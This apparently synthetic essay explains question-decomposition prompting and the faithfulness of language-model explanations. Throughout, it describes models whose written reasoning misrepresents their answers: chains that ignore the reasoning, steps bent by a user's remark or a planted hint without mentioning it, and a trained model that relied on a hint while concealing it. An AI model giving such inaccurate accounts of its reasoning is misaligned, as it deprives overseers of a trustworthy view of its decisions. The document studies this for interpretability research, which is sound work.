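# Question-Decomposition Prompting and the Faithfulness of Language Model Explanations

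## Written reasoning and what makes it a faithful explanation

In question-decomposition prompting, the user's instructions lead a language model to split a question into simpler subquestions, answer them, and build its final answer from the results. In Self-Ask, one of several formats, the model writes follow-up questions and answers them before it gives a final answer. People can read these written steps as an explanation of why the model answered as it did. But because of the way language models produce text, a model can write down sound reasoning for an answer that it reached another way.

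### Prompts, contexts and worked examples

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write this as Pr(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i−1}), the probability of token x_i given all the tokens before it. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds, and each round uses the user's words and everything the model has written so far.

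The prompt is what the user writes. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next words, so it starts as the prompt and grows with the reply. The context has a maximum length, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, the model studied in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

A prompt may contain only an instruction, or it may also include worked examples. To get a model to correct grammar, for instance, a user can show it one or two faulty sentences, each followed by its corrected version, and then a new faulty sentence with the correction left blank. Brown and colleagues called this the few-shot setting and typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples. A prompt with one example is called one-shot, and a prompt with none is called zero-shot. The examples do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.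 They work only by being in the context, where they make a continuation of the same pattern more probable. A model that sees examples containing only answers therefore tends to give only an answer.

### Chain-of-thought and its appeal as an explanation

A language model tends to show its working when the examples in its prompt do. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this as a prompting method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One of their prompts contains a solved problem about tennis balls, followed by a question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problem included only the answer. When the solved problem also included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. This reasoning, written step by step in one pass before the answer, is called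 a chain of thought (CoT). Prompting for it more than doubled the accuracy of the study's largest models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

The apple calculation looks like an account of where the 9 came from. Wei and colleagues wrote that one attraction of the method is that it offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added in parentheses that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question. Later papers have not always kept this caveat. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on CoT from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. In 217 of the papers, a method or a safety argument relied on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

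### The direct route from question to answer

When the model comes to write its answer, its context contains the question as well as the chain. The notation in *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, makes this easy to see. The model draws a chain c given the prompt p, and then an answer a given both:

c ~ p_θ(· | p)

a ~ p_θ(· | p, c)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The answer need not depend on the chain c, because the prompt p also appears in the second line. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the chain and one directly from the prompt. A model may use either or both. Xiao and Zhu raise the possibility that the answer is in effect fixed in the model's internal states within the first few tokens, in which case the rest of the chain plays no part in determining it.

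Models can answer without written reasoning, and they do so whenever nobody asks them for it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Without writing any reasoning, the model got 72.8% right zero-shot and 79.7% with worked examples. With CoT, it got 86.0%. Some of the correct answers given without reasoning must be lucky guesses, because at least a quarter of the questions were yes-or-no, but the model could evidently answer a large share of them without writing any steps. When it does write steps for one of those questions, and both the steps and the answer are correct, a reader still cannot tell whether the model used the steps to reach the answer.

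Other evidence suggests that models do use their written reasoning. When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its chain of reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell to roughly what it had been with no chain. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did no better. The benefit therefore came from meaningful text before the answer, where the model could condition on it. This is good reason to think that the model relies on the chain for problems too hard to answer directly. But these results are averages over a benchmark, so they cannot show whether the model used any particular chain or which of its steps mattered.

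### Faithfulness, plausibility, truth and accuracy

The standard terms, faithfulness and plausibility, are older than CoT prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with whether the written steps are true and whether the final answer is right.

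For example, someone might ask a model whether the Eiffel Tower was complete before the Brooklyn Bridge opened. The tower was completed in 1889 and the bridge opened in 1883, so the answer is no.

- The model writes both dates correctly, observes that 1889 is later, and answers no. But its training data contained this very comparison, and it would have answered no whatever dates it had written. The explanation is plausible, its steps are true and the answer is right, yet it is unfaithful.
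- The model writes that towers take longer to build than bridges, and answers no. That silly rule really did produce the answer. The explanation is faithful and will convince nobody.
- The model writes that the tower dates from 1899, compares 1899 with 1883, and answers no because of the comparison. One step is false, the answer is right, and the explanation is faithful.
- The model writes 1879 for the tower, makes the same comparison, and answers yes. Now the answer is wrong as well, and the explanation is still faithful.

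This makes faithfulness hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking against known correct answers does not help either, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Usefulness is not a sign of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind each prediction, but in fact highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misdescribes the model. In real cases, they worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do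 with how the model made that prediction.

A recent experiment suggests how persuasive an explanation can be, whether or not it is faithful. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took chains from some reasoning models (models trained to write long reasoning before they answer), removed any stated answer, and gave them to other such models. On a benchmark of clinical calculations, agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, though some of the added agreement was on the same wrong answer. The chains that produced more agreement also got better ratings from 15 human readers, who compared only four ways of producing a chain. These chains carry enough information to push a reader towards an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls this kind of property sufficiency, and points out that a chain can contain the information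 needed for the answer even if the model didn't rely on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and even the individual question.

### Ignored reasoning and biased reasoning

Most experiments on decomposition look for one of two failures, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues named when describing the findings of two earlier papers. Ignored reasoning is written reasoning that the final answer does not depend on. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that models often kept their answers when the experimenters cut the reasoning short or put mistakes into it. Biased reasoning is written reasoning shaped by an influence that it does not mention. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found models justifying answers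 that were biased against particular demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

The model that recalled the Eiffel Tower comparison from its training data is an example of ignored reasoning. As an example of biased reasoning, suppose the user adds, "I'm fairly sure the tower came first." The model writes that the tower dates from 1881, concludes that it came before the bridge, and answers yes. Without the user's remark it would have written 1889, but it never mentions the remark.

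In this second case the answer may depend completely on the written steps. If 1881 were changed to 1889 in the text, the model might well switch its answer to no. An experimenter who altered only the steps would see that the answer depends on them but miss why the false date was there. A model's answer can also be unaffected by the user's suggestions and still not depend on the written steps. A prompt format could in principle fix one failure without fixing the other, so the two need separate tests.

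Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, make a similar distinction in a prompt that asks a model to be faithful. They warn the model not to write anything that does not represent its true reasoning, and not to leave out anything causally important to the answer. Ignored reasoning violates the first instruction, while biased reasoning always violates the second and often the first as well.

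### Four conditions, and how far behavioural tests reach

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down further, into four conditions. Causal relevance requires each step to affect the answer, so a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The correct answer is 30 cm, but adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt can lead the model to answer 32 without mentioning that line. Completeness requires the reasoning to include every factor that causally affected the answer, though not every operation inside the network. Soundness requires the steps to meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic, or legal constraints for a legal question.

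Barez and colleagues describe the four conditions as jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because the model may itself reason badly. The second statement fits the definition of faithfulness better, since an accurate record of a bad inference has to include the error, as with the model that compared 1879 with 1883. It seems best to treat soundness as a separate, desirable property of reasoning, which readers can often assess from the text alone. For example, if a chain computes the triangle's longest side as 16 cm and uses 13 cm a line later, a careful reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model.

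Testing the causal conditions requires experiments. A behavioural test changes a model's input text and records the output, without examining the network's internal activity. Altering or deleting a written step tests whether it is causally relevant, but the results can be hard to interpret. The edited chain may be unlike anything the model would have written, so the answer could change because the text is unusual. Networks also often have several internal routes to the same result, so another route can take over when an edit blocks one. An unchanged answer therefore does not establish what the step contributed before the edit.

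Planting a hint in the question tests causal dependence and, to a limited extent, completeness. If the answer follows the hint and the chain does not mention it, the chain has left out something that affected the answer. If the chain does mention the hint, the result covers only the influence that the experimenter planted. The chain may still omit other influences, and its remaining steps may have no effect on the answer.

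Behavioural tests can therefore reveal omissions from a chain, but they cannot show that it is complete. The hardest case is a model that gets part of its answer from a memorised pattern while writing out a coherent textbook derivation. If the derivation also affects the answer, altering its steps will make the model appear to rely on it, and there is no planted hint to trace. Of the methods Barez and colleagues list, only those that examine activity inside the network can detect such a shortcut.

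## What decomposition prompts make a model write

Decomposition prompts change how a model lays out its reasoning, and some also change what text is in the model's context while it writes. An easy question that Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked their model shows both effects: "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" Choice A was yes and choice B was no. The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, so the answer is A.

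### One question in four formats

For plain CoT, the context contains worked examples, then the question with its two choices. The experimenters write the first words of the model's reply, "Let's think step by step", and the model continues. If it follows the examples, it will write a numbered list: The Shins formed in 1996, Paramore formed in 2004, therefore The Shins came first and the answer is A. A second message then asks for the single most likely answer. The experimenters start this reply too, with "The correct answer is choice" and an opening bracket, so the model only has to supply a letter. The chain probably already contains that letter, as it does in all three CoT examples the paper prints.

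Self-Ask turns the statements into questions. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model marks each question with the words "Follow up" and answers it before writing the next. For the two bands, it would ask when The Shins formed, answer 1996, ask when Paramore formed, answer 2004, and finish with yes. A search engine can answer the follow-ups instead. The method grew out of research on the compositionality gap (cases where a model can answer the parts of a question but not the whole). It scored a few percentage points higher than CoT on three benchmarks of multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts.

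Surveys differ on whether Self-Ask is one prompt or several. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the model as decomposing and solving the question in a single pass. *A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models* (2023) describes repeatedly asking the model whether it needs follow-up questions. The descriptions may differ because either the model or a search engine can answer the follow-ups. A model that answers its own can write everything in a single pass, but if a search engine answers them, the software has to interrupt the model after each one and paste in the result. The original question stays in the context either way.

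The text from CoT decomposition looks much the same. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prompted the model to split the question into self-contained subquestions, avoid trivial ones, put tags around each subquestion and subanswer, and write an end marker when it had all the information it needed. For the question about the bands, the model wrote a subquestion about when The Shins formed and answered 1996, then wrote one about when Paramore formed, answered 2004, and stopped. When prompted for the most likely choice, it picked A.

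With factored decomposition, the model produced the same two subquestions and subanswers, word for word. But it wrote "1996" in a context that contained only general instructions, a few unrelated examples and the question of when The Shins formed. Nothing in that context mentioned Paramore or indicated that two dates would be compared. The model then received the original question, the choices and the two question-and-answer pairs in a separate prompt, and it picked A. Someone who reads only the finished explanation cannot tell which of the two decomposition formats produced it.

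The model did not write down in either format that 1996 is earlier than 2004. A similar omission occurs in a longer example that Radhakrishnan and colleagues use to introduce the methods, which asks whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the plain CoT version, the model assumes that Scooby weighs about 150 pounds, likens the pouch to a small pillowcase, and argues that he is far too big. In both decomposed versions, it establishes that he is a Great Dane and gives the sizes of a Great Dane and a pouch, but it doesn't write the step from those sizes to "no." Anyone can fill in that step here, but with a harder question the missing step could be the one a reader most needs to check.

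Decomposition sometimes keeps the last step. One question was which of two blocks with unequal mass speeds up more under the same force. The model first wrote a subquestion asking for Newton's second law and ended with one asking which block accelerates more, so the final subanswer also answered the original question.

### The factored procedure

The question about the two bands needs only one round of subquestions because neither date depends on the other. The first worked example in the prompt, shown below, has more structure. Its goal is to find the maiden name of the wife of the NBA player who holds the all-time scoring record.

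1. The model sees the original question q with its answer choices and writes a first list of subquestions, l_1 = [q_{1,1}, q_{1,2}, …]. These are: Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record? Who is the wife of [answer 1]? What is the maiden name of [answer 2]? The brackets stand for tags that refer to subanswers the model does not have yet.
2. The software takes every subquestion that contains no such reference and puts each one into a fresh context. Only the first subquestion qualifies. The model answers that LeBron James holds the record.
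3. The software returns this subanswer to the context where the model wrote the list. The model writes an updated list, l_2, by copying, deleting or editing the remaining subquestions. The next one now reads: Who is the wife of LeBron James?
4. The answering and updating repeat. The model learns that the wife is Savannah James, asks for the maiden name of Savannah James, and gets Brinson.
5. With nothing left to ask, the model writes a stop signal.
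6. The software collects the pairs of subquestions and subanswers, x = [(q_1, a_1), (q_2, a_2), (q_3, a_3)], and gives them to the model in a new prompt together with the original question and choices. This is recomposition. The model picks choice C, Brinson.

The model can answer several subquestions in the same round. In another worked example, it has to find the sum of the largest prime and the largest odd number between 1 and 10. It lists the primes and the odd numbers in separate contexts in the first round, picks the largest of each in the second, and adds 7 and 9 in the third.

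The model's context includes the original question and all the answer choices when it writes the subquestions, revises the list, and gives the final answer. The original question is absent only while the model answers the subquestions.

The answering prompt lets the model reason before it gives a subanswer, as two of its five examples do. The model then puts the result in tags, or writes "Unknown" if it lacks the context to answer, as in an example that asks for the name of "the dog" with no other information. Only the tagged result seems to be kept, since the subanswers in the collected explanations are mostly a few words long. If so, the explanation omits any reasoning the model wrote before a subanswer.

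In the recomposition prompt, the experimenters tell the model that they have carefully selected the subanswers for accuracy and that it "should defer to them on all matters". This isn't true, because the same model had just written the subanswers and nobody checked them. The instructions for CoT decomposition contain no such line. So when a model sticks closely to its subanswers at recomposition, it may do so partly because of the separate contexts and partly because it was told to.

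### Who sees the original question, and when the model chooses what to ask

Two older methods are easily confused with these formats. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the model first lists all the subquestions. The software then asks them in order, including the earlier subquestions and subanswers in each prompt, and asks the original question last. For the two bands, the model would give the first date, then the second date with the first in its prompt, and then answer the original question with both dates in its prompt. For school mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues merged listing and answering into a single prompt, so the model has the original question in its context throughout.

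In *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (2022), the model chooses one simple question, answers it, and uses the answer to choose the next, rather than listing the questions in advance. The method is for questions about a passage of text. When the model answers a simple question, its prompt includes the passage and that question but not the complex one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the method as a less flexible version of factored decomposition.

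| Format | Can the model see the original question when it answers a subquestion? | When does the model write the subquestions? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Ask | Yes | One at a time, after earlier answers |
| CoT decomposition | Yes | One at a time, after earlier answers |
| Least-to-most, one prompt | Yes | All before the first answer |
| Least-to-most, separate prompts | Not until the final step | All before the first answer |
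| Successive prompting | No | One at a time, after earlier answers |
| Factored decomposition | No | As a list, which it revises after each round |

Papers tend to classify the methods by one column or the other. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey, separates methods that generate all the subquestions in advance from those that alternate between questions and answers. *Decomposed Prompting* (2022) compares its own method with the two older ones mainly by how the subquestions depend on one another. Its method also lets different prompts or ordinary computer programs answer different subquestions, so part of the resulting explanation records work the model didn't do.

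For faithfulness, the first column is likely to matter more, because a subanswer cannot draw on a question that was not in the context. The separation can also affect accuracy. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models ready-made, hand-checked decompositions. A model got either the whole decomposition in one context or each subquestion alone, without the original question or the other steps. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-hop questions, Qwen2.5-72B got 31.7% right when asked directly, 58.5% with everything in one context and 61.0% with separate contexts. The one-context prompt also had worked examples, which the direct prompt lacked, so decomposition may not account for the whole gain. GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models in the study, gained little on Bamboogle from either format. On MuSiQue, a harder set, it got 53.9% right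 when asked directly and 54.3% with one context, but only 46.1% with separate contexts.

Madhwal and colleagues compare contexts more cleanly than Radhakrishnan and colleagues, where the model writes its own subquestions and may write different ones in each format. But Madhwal and colleagues also removed the step where a model decides what to ask, and that decision shapes most of what a reader sees.

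### What the explanations contain

Radhakrishnan and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found the decompositions generally sensible. They describe several recurring patterns but don't report how often each one occurs.

The model often goes through the answer choices one at a time. Given an unfinished sentence about what it means for skunks to have a "stink sack", it wrote separate subquestions on whether having one means that an animal cannot smell, that other creatures avoid it, that it gives birth to live young, or that it is a predator. The subanswers were no, yes, no and no. Such subanswers are easy to check and lead directly to the final answer, but they can explain little. In another sample, about how to describe the heat level at which a shoe changes form, the model wrote only "No" for three of the four choices.

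The shoe sample came from factored decomposition, which answers subquestions in separate contexts that leave out the original question. But each subquestion repeated nearly all of that question with one of the choices attached. When a model works by elimination, separating the contexts hides less of the question than one might expect.

The model also tends to begin with a question about the general topic. Before it went through the choices about skunks, it wrote a question about what having a stink sack means. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that later subquestions only sometimes use this background, so a reader cannot assume that an opening subanswer contributed anything. *SteerSearch* (2026), a paper on models that search for information, includes a checklist that rejects subquestions asking only for general background. That makes sense for a search engine, which needs a definite target,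 but the opening question about Newton's second law was useful for comparing the blocks.

Some subquestions are unclear without the earlier answers. One factored sample concerns whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. The model first asked which pests commonly affect eggplants, and got a list. It then asked whether spiders eat "those kinds of pests or parasites", and next whether spiders can help control "those pests/parasites". The context for each of these two subquestions didn't include the list, so the model couldn't know which pests were meant, but it still answered yes to the last one. Someone reading the collected pairs in order would assume that "those" refers to the list, and would see a connected argument where the model had answered a vaguer question.

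The experimenters try to prevent this by telling the model that they will show each subquestion to someone who has not seen the original problem, and by forbidding phrases such as "the teacher" unless the subquestion explains who the teacher is. Three years later, *SteerSearch* still needs a rule against "that person" and "this film".

When the model fails to get an answer to a badly phrased subquestion, it may repeat the subquestion and fail again. The final answer then has to come from the other subanswers or from the model's existing knowledge about the original question, and the explanation does not show which.

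Occasionally the subanswers support more than one choice. One sample asks when you should watch out for vampires. Choice A is that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real, and the others are at night (B), in dark places (C), and during the full moon (D). In the factored version, every subquestion begins by asking about "common folklore and mythology". The subanswers are that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night, and that the phase of the moon affects them. The last subquestion restates all of this in one sentence and asks when to watch out. Its subanswer is "During a new moon", which is not among the choices, and the model then picks C, dark places.

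The model may have reasoned that nights with a new moon are dark, but it didn't write that, and it gave no reason for rejecting choice A or choice B, each supported by a subanswer. In the CoT decomposition version of the same question, the model wrote that vampires are fictional and that they come out at night, and picked B. That choice at least matches the last subanswer, although the first still points to A. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observe that a model can answer correctly from conflicting subanswers like these, but that a faithful explanation would ideally discuss which of the supported choices is correct.

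Research on other tasks suggests that models often make mistakes when they combine the parts. In *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), a study of models that translate questions into database queries, human judges found 96.9% of 258 subquestions valid, but errors still arose afterwards. One request was for the 15 states with the most bridges, with each state's rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. The ranks should cover all the states, so the query has to compute them before it selects the 15. The model identified the right subtasks but lost this requirement when it combined them. An explanation can therefore contain only reasonable subquestions and correct subanswers, and omit the mistake that led to a wrong answer.

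At the other extreme, the subquestions may only restate the original question. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to generate and answer its own subquestions about pictures. When the question was what sport people were playing, the subquestions were sometimes what activity they were doing and what game it was. These restatements look like steps but draw no new information from the picture. The training helped overall on one benchmark of 500 questions, correcting 69 of the untrained model's wrong answers but making 42 of its right answers wrong. The losses were concentrated in simple questions, such as what colour an object was. In many of those cases, a subanswer contained the right concept, but the final answer reworded it into a term that did not match the expected answer.

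### How much the worked examples supply

The model produced all of these patterns just after reading 14 worked examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues originally chose the 14 questions for factored decomposition, then used them for every other format that had examples. They began with simple questions of their own and added more from the training sets of the benchmarks they were testing. As they went, they revised the examples to fix failures in the model's output, including subquestions that could not stand alone. For the reasoning in the examples, they either sampled from a model until the reasoning was valid or edited the steps by hand.

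So the samples cannot show how a model decomposes questions on its own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that the most noticeable pattern, the process of elimination, reflects the examples in the context. The model also still wrote subquestions that don't make sense alone, even after the researchers had written instructions against them and revised the examples to prevent them. A less polished prompt would presumably produce more.

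The examples in a prompt can even lead a model not to decompose a question. One of the 14 questions is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States. In the CoT decomposition prompt, the subquestion is where he was born, and the answer is Gary, Indiana. In the factored prompt, the only subquestion is the original question, word for word. A model that imitates this will sometimes explain an answer by repeating the question and the answer, which leaves the reader with nothing to check. The researchers had a sensible reason to include such an example, since they also told the model not to decompose more than necessary.

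The reasoning readers see was also selected for its appeal. For each piece of text, the model sampled five candidates, and a second model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, picked the best. This applied to all the formats, so it does not favour one over another, but it is another reason not to judge any of them by how convincing they look.

The study did not run the decomposition formats without examples, so how much of the structure the model copied is an open question. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives a partial answer. They tested a GPT-3 model on joining the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". Their CoT and least-to-most prompts used the same two example lists, but the solution for the longer list started from scratch in the CoT prompt and from the shorter list's result in the least-to-most prompt. On lists of 12 words, accuracy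 was 31.8% with CoT and 74.0% with least-to-most. The least-to-most method also split up each new list beforehand, so the wording of the examples cannot account for the whole difference. Still, the model picked up a way of working from the prompt, and the change in accuracy suggests that it was using the method it wrote down.

Newer models may depend less on the examples in a prompt. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples did not improve the reasoning of recent strong models, which tended to ignore their content, and that the examples mainly brought the output into the expected format. That finding is about plain CoT. If it also holds for decomposition, a strong model would get the visible structure of its output from the prompt and its ability to answer from elsewhere. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a 2023 model, which may have depended on the examples for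 more than format.

An explanation can be faithful even if the model copied its structure from the examples in the prompt. The model may go through the answer choices only because the examples did, but still base its answer on the results. The explanation would then accurately describe how the model answered under that prompt. We would learn little from it about how the model answers the same question when nobody has shown it a procedure, which is how most people ask.

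## Why answering subquestions separately could make reasoning more faithful

Answering subquestions separately could make reasoning more faithful because a model cannot be influenced by text that is missing from its context. How much this helps depends on which text is missing at each stage, which is easier to see in a diagram of the possible influences.

### Two routes from prompt to answer

The two routes from a prompt P to an answer A, through the written chain C or around it, can be drawn like this:

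P → C → A

P → A

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* derives three requirements from this picture, and a faithful chain has to meet all of them.

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it is zero when the chain settles the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. This is conditional mutual information, or how much the prompt still reveals about the answer to someone who already has the chain. A clearly positive value means that information took the direct route.
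- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, so that changing the chain changes the answer.

Sufficiency and completeness are linked, although the paper calls the three properties logically independent. By definition, I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C), and the last term cannot be negative, so I(P; A | C) is at most H(A | C). If a chain fully determines the answer, both quantities are zero and the chain counts as complete.

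A biased chain can still pass the completeness test. The chain that misdated the Eiffel Tower to suit the user's remark passes because it settles the answer, and the remark affected the answer through that chain. Closing the direct route would prevent the model from answering without using its reasoning, but it would not remove a bias that has already shaped the steps.

### Measuring the routes

The three requirements are ideals, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes several ways to estimate how close a chain comes to them. For sufficiency, a separate reference model q reads the chain, and the measure is its uncertainty about the answer, H_q(A | C). For the other two, one pair of measures compares the model's usual probabilities for the answer with its probabilities when part of the context is blocked:

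KL-DE = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A high KL-DE (for "direct effect") means the probabilities shift when the prompt can no longer directly influence the answer, and a high KL-Nec means they shift when the chain can no longer influence it.

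A second pair uses gradients, which describe how strongly a small change in one quantity affects another. Each token t enters the network as a vector e_t, and L_A is a penalty that grows as the model finds the answer less probable:

g_t = ‖ ∂L_A / ∂e_t ‖₂

Grad-DE = Σ_{t∈P} g_t / Σ_{t∈P∪C∪A} g_t

Grad-Nec = Σ_{t∈C} g_t / Σ_{t∈P∪C∪A} g_t

Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the chain's share.

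To check the measures, the researchers compared two reasoning models on hard science questions, using only cases where a planted hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but KL-Nec reversed the order. With only two models to rank, a measure could easily get the order right by chance. Also, KL-DE becomes erratic when the model is almost certain of its answer.

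Blocking part of a context isolates the answer less than starting a new context does. The block stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, but the model has already processed the chain of reasoning with the prompt in its context. Its internal state at each word of the chain may therefore hold information about the prompt that the word itself does not express. A new context receives only text, so a person could read everything that reaches it. This is perhaps the best argument for separate contexts.

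The researchers also tried blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt during training. They used a small model and arithmetic problems that came with a guess from "a Stanford professor", which was right three times out of four. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the guess but seldom mention it. With the block applied during each training update, the model mentioned the guess much more often. It still used the guess, so the block mainly made that reliance easier for a reader to see.

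### What each format blocks

For decomposition, the chain splits into subquestions L and subanswers S. Let Q be the original question, including the answer choices and anything else the user wrote. In CoT decomposition, where everything happens in one context, all of these direct influences are possible:

Q → L, Q → S, L → S, Q → A, L → A, S → A

Earlier subanswers can also affect later subquestions. CoT decomposition leaves all of these effects in place. Factored decomposition removes only the original question's direct effect on the subanswers (Q → S), because the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question.

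Factored decomposition removes an arrow from the route through the written reasoning. The direct route, Q → A, remains because the model sees the original question again at recomposition. Factored decomposition should therefore protect most clearly against biased reasoning, since a user's suggestion cannot directly distort a subanswer.

Answering subquestions separately protects less directly against the model ignoring its own reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected some protection because later subquestions often include earlier subanswers. In the maiden-name example, if the model had named a player other than LeBron James, the later subquestions would have been about that player's wife. But subquestions can depend on each other in the same way in CoT decomposition, and this dependence is stronger between subquestions than between the final answer and any subquestion.

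For CoT decomposition, Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggested that it may be harder for a model to write a biased set of subquestions and subanswers than a biased series of statements. This is a guess about how models behave, and if it is wrong for some model, nothing in the format would prevent the bias.

Separate contexts also hide the subanswers from one another. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, study this kind of influence between steps. For a step x_i, they find a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows, σ(x_i), and measure how much the step also depends on the others:

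I( x_i ; earlier steps outside σ(x_i) | q, σ(x_i) )

When all the reasoning happens in a single context, this hidden dependence can be large even if every step looks well supported. In factored decomposition, a subanswer can use an earlier result only if the subquestion conveys it. However, the formula holds the question q fixed, so it does not measure influence that comes directly from the question.

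### Two places where a bias can still enter

Suppose a user asks, "Which ferry company is safer, Alder or Birch? I've always trusted Alder." Alder has had 6 accidents in 300,000 crossings, and Birch has had 9 in 900,000. Birch is safer, with one accident per 100,000 crossings against Alder's two.

The user's remark could affect which subquestions the model asks. For example, the model might ask only how many accidents each company has had, get 6 for Alder and 9 for Birch from separate contexts, and answer Alder. Both subanswers are correct and unaffected by the remark. The final answer depends on them, since changing the 9 to a 3 would probably change it to Birch. But the remark led the model to leave out the number of crossings, and the explanation doesn't show this.

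The remark could instead take effect at recomposition. This time the model asks about crossings too and collects all four numbers. It then sees the remark again with the numbers and answers Alder anyway. The model ignores its reasoning here, and changing the numbers might not change the answer. Readers will notice the problem if they work out the two rates, but not if they only look for false statements, because the model doesn't have to write down the comparison.

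The wording of a subquestion can also carry a bias into a fresh context, for example "Is Alder the safer company, as people say?" Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore expected protection only "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features". They recognised that the model might ignore subanswers that conflict with its bias at recomposition, but expected this to do less harm than biased subanswers would. The procedure's only means of ensuring this is the instruction to defer to the subanswers.

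### Keeping the question away from the conclusion

A stricter design also hides the question when the model draws its conclusion. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each reasoning step in two. In the selection stage, the model receives a question and a list of facts, and picks a few of the facts. In the inference stage, it receives only some worked examples and those facts, and writes what follows from the facts. The software adds the new statement to the list and repeats the cycle a fixed number of times. The last inference is the answer.

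One question was "What is Emily afraid of?" The model selected the facts that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and inferred that Emily is afraid of mice. It is very unlikely to have got this answer from general knowledge. It also couldn't invent a supporting fact, because the software made it score the listed facts and took the most probable one. When the researchers let the model write its selections freely, it often made facts up.

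On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters got 58.75% right with this method and 41.32% with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Hiding the question evidently did not reduce accuracy, but the lists contained everything the model needed, and open questions are harder to split this cleanly.

Bias can still enter at the selection stage. Creswell and colleagues describe a puzzle in which the model has to infer the colour of a lion called Greg from the colours of other animals. If the list includes a white lion and a green one, the choice between them decides the answer. The written steps show which lion the model chose but not why it chose that one.

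In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) trained a model for each of the two stages and added a third model to decide when to stop. The third model receives the question and the latest inference, and outputs only whether it can answer the question. If it can, it receives a second prompt with the inference and the answer choices, but not the question, and chooses the answer that best matches the inference.

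They compared this system with a model that writes a proof and then an answer in one pass. In one test, they removed the facts needed to solve true-or-false logic problems and left only the general rules. The one-pass model still got 61.2% right, compared with 65.4% when it had the facts, so its answers can't have depended much on valid proofs. The three-part system fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mostly because it indicated that it could not answer.

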